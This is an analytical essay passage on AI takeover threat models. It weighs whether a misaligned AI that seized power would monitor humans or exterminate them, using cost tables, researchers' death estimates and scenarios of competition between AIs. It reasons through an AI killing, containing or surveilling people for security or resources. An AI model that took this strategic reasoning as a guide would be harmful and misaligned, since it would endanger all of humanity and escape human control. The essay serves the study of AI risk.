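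Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI would be in no hurry, since once humans had permanently lost control, it could take billions of years to drive them extinct. This is a good answer to the claim that people would be hard to kill, but it weakens the argument that the AI would have to kill them for its own safety. An AI that can safely leave people alive for centuries has already contained them. It might still kill them to remove the small risk they still pose, which adds up over time.

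### How the comparison changes as the AI gets stronger

As an AI gets stronger, both watching and killing rivals get easier, so its choice depends on which gets easier faster. The table uses invented numbers to show one way this could happen. In each sum, the first number is what the AI uses up or loses, and the second is the remaining chance that it loses everything, both as shares of everything it expects to have.

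| Strength of the AI | Watching everyone | Killing everyone | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely able to take over | 1% + 20% = 21% | 20% + 30% = 50% | Watching |
| Can live without humans, but cannot reliably watch them | 0.1% + 2% = 2.1% | 0.5% + 0.5% = 1% | Killing |
| Completely dominant | 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.501 billionths | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 billionths | Killing, by 0.3 billionths |

The weakest AI can neither kill people nor watch them safely, so it might do best to hide and wait. The AI in the middle row has the strongest security reason to kill, because it no longer needs people but still has good reason to fear them. For the dominant AI, the difference between killing and watching is so small that almost any other consideration could outweigh it. If it valued human lives at a billionth of its resources, it would lose the equivalent of 1.2 billionths by killing everyone, so it would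 watch them instead. The same preference would make no practical difference to the AI in the middle row.

Different numbers could make watching the better choice in the middle row too. Much depends on whether an AI learns to watch people reliably before it learns to live without them. Recording and reading what people say is already cheap, so watching might come first. But to stop people in time, the AI would need robots or obedient police. Robots good enough for that could probably also do much of the work that makes people useful, so the AI might gain both abilities at about the same time.

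Christiano thinks a powerful AI could guard against humans with very few resources, so he expects mainly weaker systems to kill for security. They might kill people to carry out threats, or because they could not find another way to make sure humans were harmless. Greenblatt adds that an AI whose takeover was incomplete might kill most people to keep the power it had. Taiwan's Nationalists did most of their killing in their early years on the island, when they knew least about whom to trust.

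This dangerous period could be long. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the first AIs as capable as humans might try to delay superintelligence because they would not know how to make it share their goals. This might delay it by decades. In the meantime, AIs could come into conflict with humans without having an overwhelming advantage.

### How much an AI would have to care

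Researchers disagree about whether a dominant AI would have even a slight preference for keeping people alive. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that it would have some small reason to do so. It might care about people, or expect someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing them. One reader of the notes puts the chance at no more than 10–15%.

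Another objection is that someone can care slightly about something and still devote no resources to it. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gives the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. He spends nothing on apples, rather than 1% of his money, because he always prefers another peach. A billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount, and the AI might prefer to use it for something else. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, however much that turned out to be. He thinks such a preference is plausible because many humans would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy.

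Mohseni's model of caring is closer to the commenter's. The AI gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the rest to its own goal. The weight it needs depends on how much it could otherwise do with the resources people use. The table applies his formula, assuming that people need a thousandth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

| Output of the AI's goal per unit of resources | Smallest weight on human welfare that is enough |
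|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 million | 99.9% |

Mohseni concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its goals would have to match human interests almost perfectly for people to stay as well off as before. This assumes that the AI can always find good uses for more resources. If its goals can be fully satisfied, or if technology reduces what people need as fast as it improves the AI, the weight it must give human interests stays well below 100%. Keeping people alive could also take much less than keeping them as well off as before, so an AI could care about them less than these figures imply and still let them live.

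### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. By takeover, he means that AIs seize effectively all power, mostly by means other than deals they keep with humans. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, so he isn't predicting that half of people will die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

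The table compares his guesses for each cause with Christiano's views. Greenblatt's causes overlap, so the numbers do not simply add up.

| Reason for killing | Christiano's view | Greenblatt's guess, given a takeover | Could monitoring remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take power or keep it | Likely mainly from weaker AIs | 25% of people die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial growth has not already caused extinction | Partly |
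| Industrial growth by an AI that does not care about people | Possible, but less likely than the other reasons | 30% of people die on average, with a 15% chance of extinction | No |
| The AI has other preferences, such as turning Earth into a data centre or disliking people | More likely than simple indifference | For AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent: 8% chance of many deaths, 4% chance of extinction | No |
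| War between AIs | The most likely reason | Included in the other causes | No |

The first row covers all the deaths that reliable monitoring might prevent, and some that it could not, such as deaths in failed takeover attempts, which would mostly happen before any AI could watch everybody. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. The row applies in the other 85% of cases, so it comes to about 21% of people overall. He later became more pessimistic about industrial growth. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that it would kill more than half of people at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%.

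John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, estimates that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. He thinks the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. If an AI's factories began boiling the oceans, for instance, people would either stop the AI or become enough of a threat that it exterminated them.

Levin also argues that the things that keep people alive tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compares the possible outcomes to fatal airliner crashes. He says about half of these crashes kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share.

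Levin's argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that humans can still hurt. A dominant AI could let people resist without endangering itself, or move them into shelters before damaging the environment. His comparison with air crashes is weaker, because nobody chooses whom to spare in a crash. An AI that depended on some people, or wanted to keep some as a precaution, might deliberately kill most people but not all. Levin allows for a tiny fraction surviving in zoo-like conditions, but he counts this together with extinction.

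Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may differ partly because they count different outcomes as takeovers. Without assuming that a takeover happens, Levin gives a 29% chance of near or total extinction, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His 89% follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of people on average. His average would then leave out takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people, which Greenblatt would include.

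### Competition between AIs

Delay matters much more to an AI with competitors. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would cause only a short delay, and a single AI would lose almost nothing by it. Suppose instead that two equally large AIs both double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Both could pause without either falling behind, but only if each could make sure that the other had paused too.

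Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI at war might take people's food and energy even if it did not want to harm them. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing people. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of benefiting, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would.

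On the other hand, an AI that already has powerful rivals gains less security from killing people, because those rivals would remain and may be more dangerous than anything humans could build. It might also want human allies against them. In one of Thompson's models, AIs compete for people's output, and people can move away from an AI that takes too much. But this protects people only if they have somewhere to go and something to offer. In Mohseni's model, competition raises what humans receive only up to the value of their help, which falls to zero once AIs can manage without them.

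AIs that treat people well may also lose out over time. In the same model, an AI that leaves people some resources grows more slowly than one that takes everything, unless other AIs or humans punish the second one. Suppose a good AI leaves people 2% of its resources. If monitors catch one in ten bad AIs and take 10% of their resources, the average penalty is 1%, which is less than the 2% a bad AI keeps by leaving people nothing, so the bad AIs spread. Here the monitors have to watch AIs rather than people, and the monitoring becomes less reliable if bad AIs do some of it.

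### Killing people who are not a threat

Monitoring addresses only the security motive for killing. An AI that could reliably stop every attempt to build a rival might still have a use for the land people live on or the energy they use. People who could not harm it could die because it built factories on the land where they grew their food.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to kill people unless they were a real threat. It could get energy and materials elsewhere, probably more easily in space, and looking after people well would use a negligible share of its resources. If this is right, security is the main remaining motive for killing people, and good monitoring could remove most of the danger they pose.

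But an AI that can mine asteroids could use the Earth as well, and it would probably start here because its first factories would be here. Leaving the planet habitable would slow those factories down, if only slightly. An AI that did not care about people at all would have no reason to accept even a small delay for their sake.
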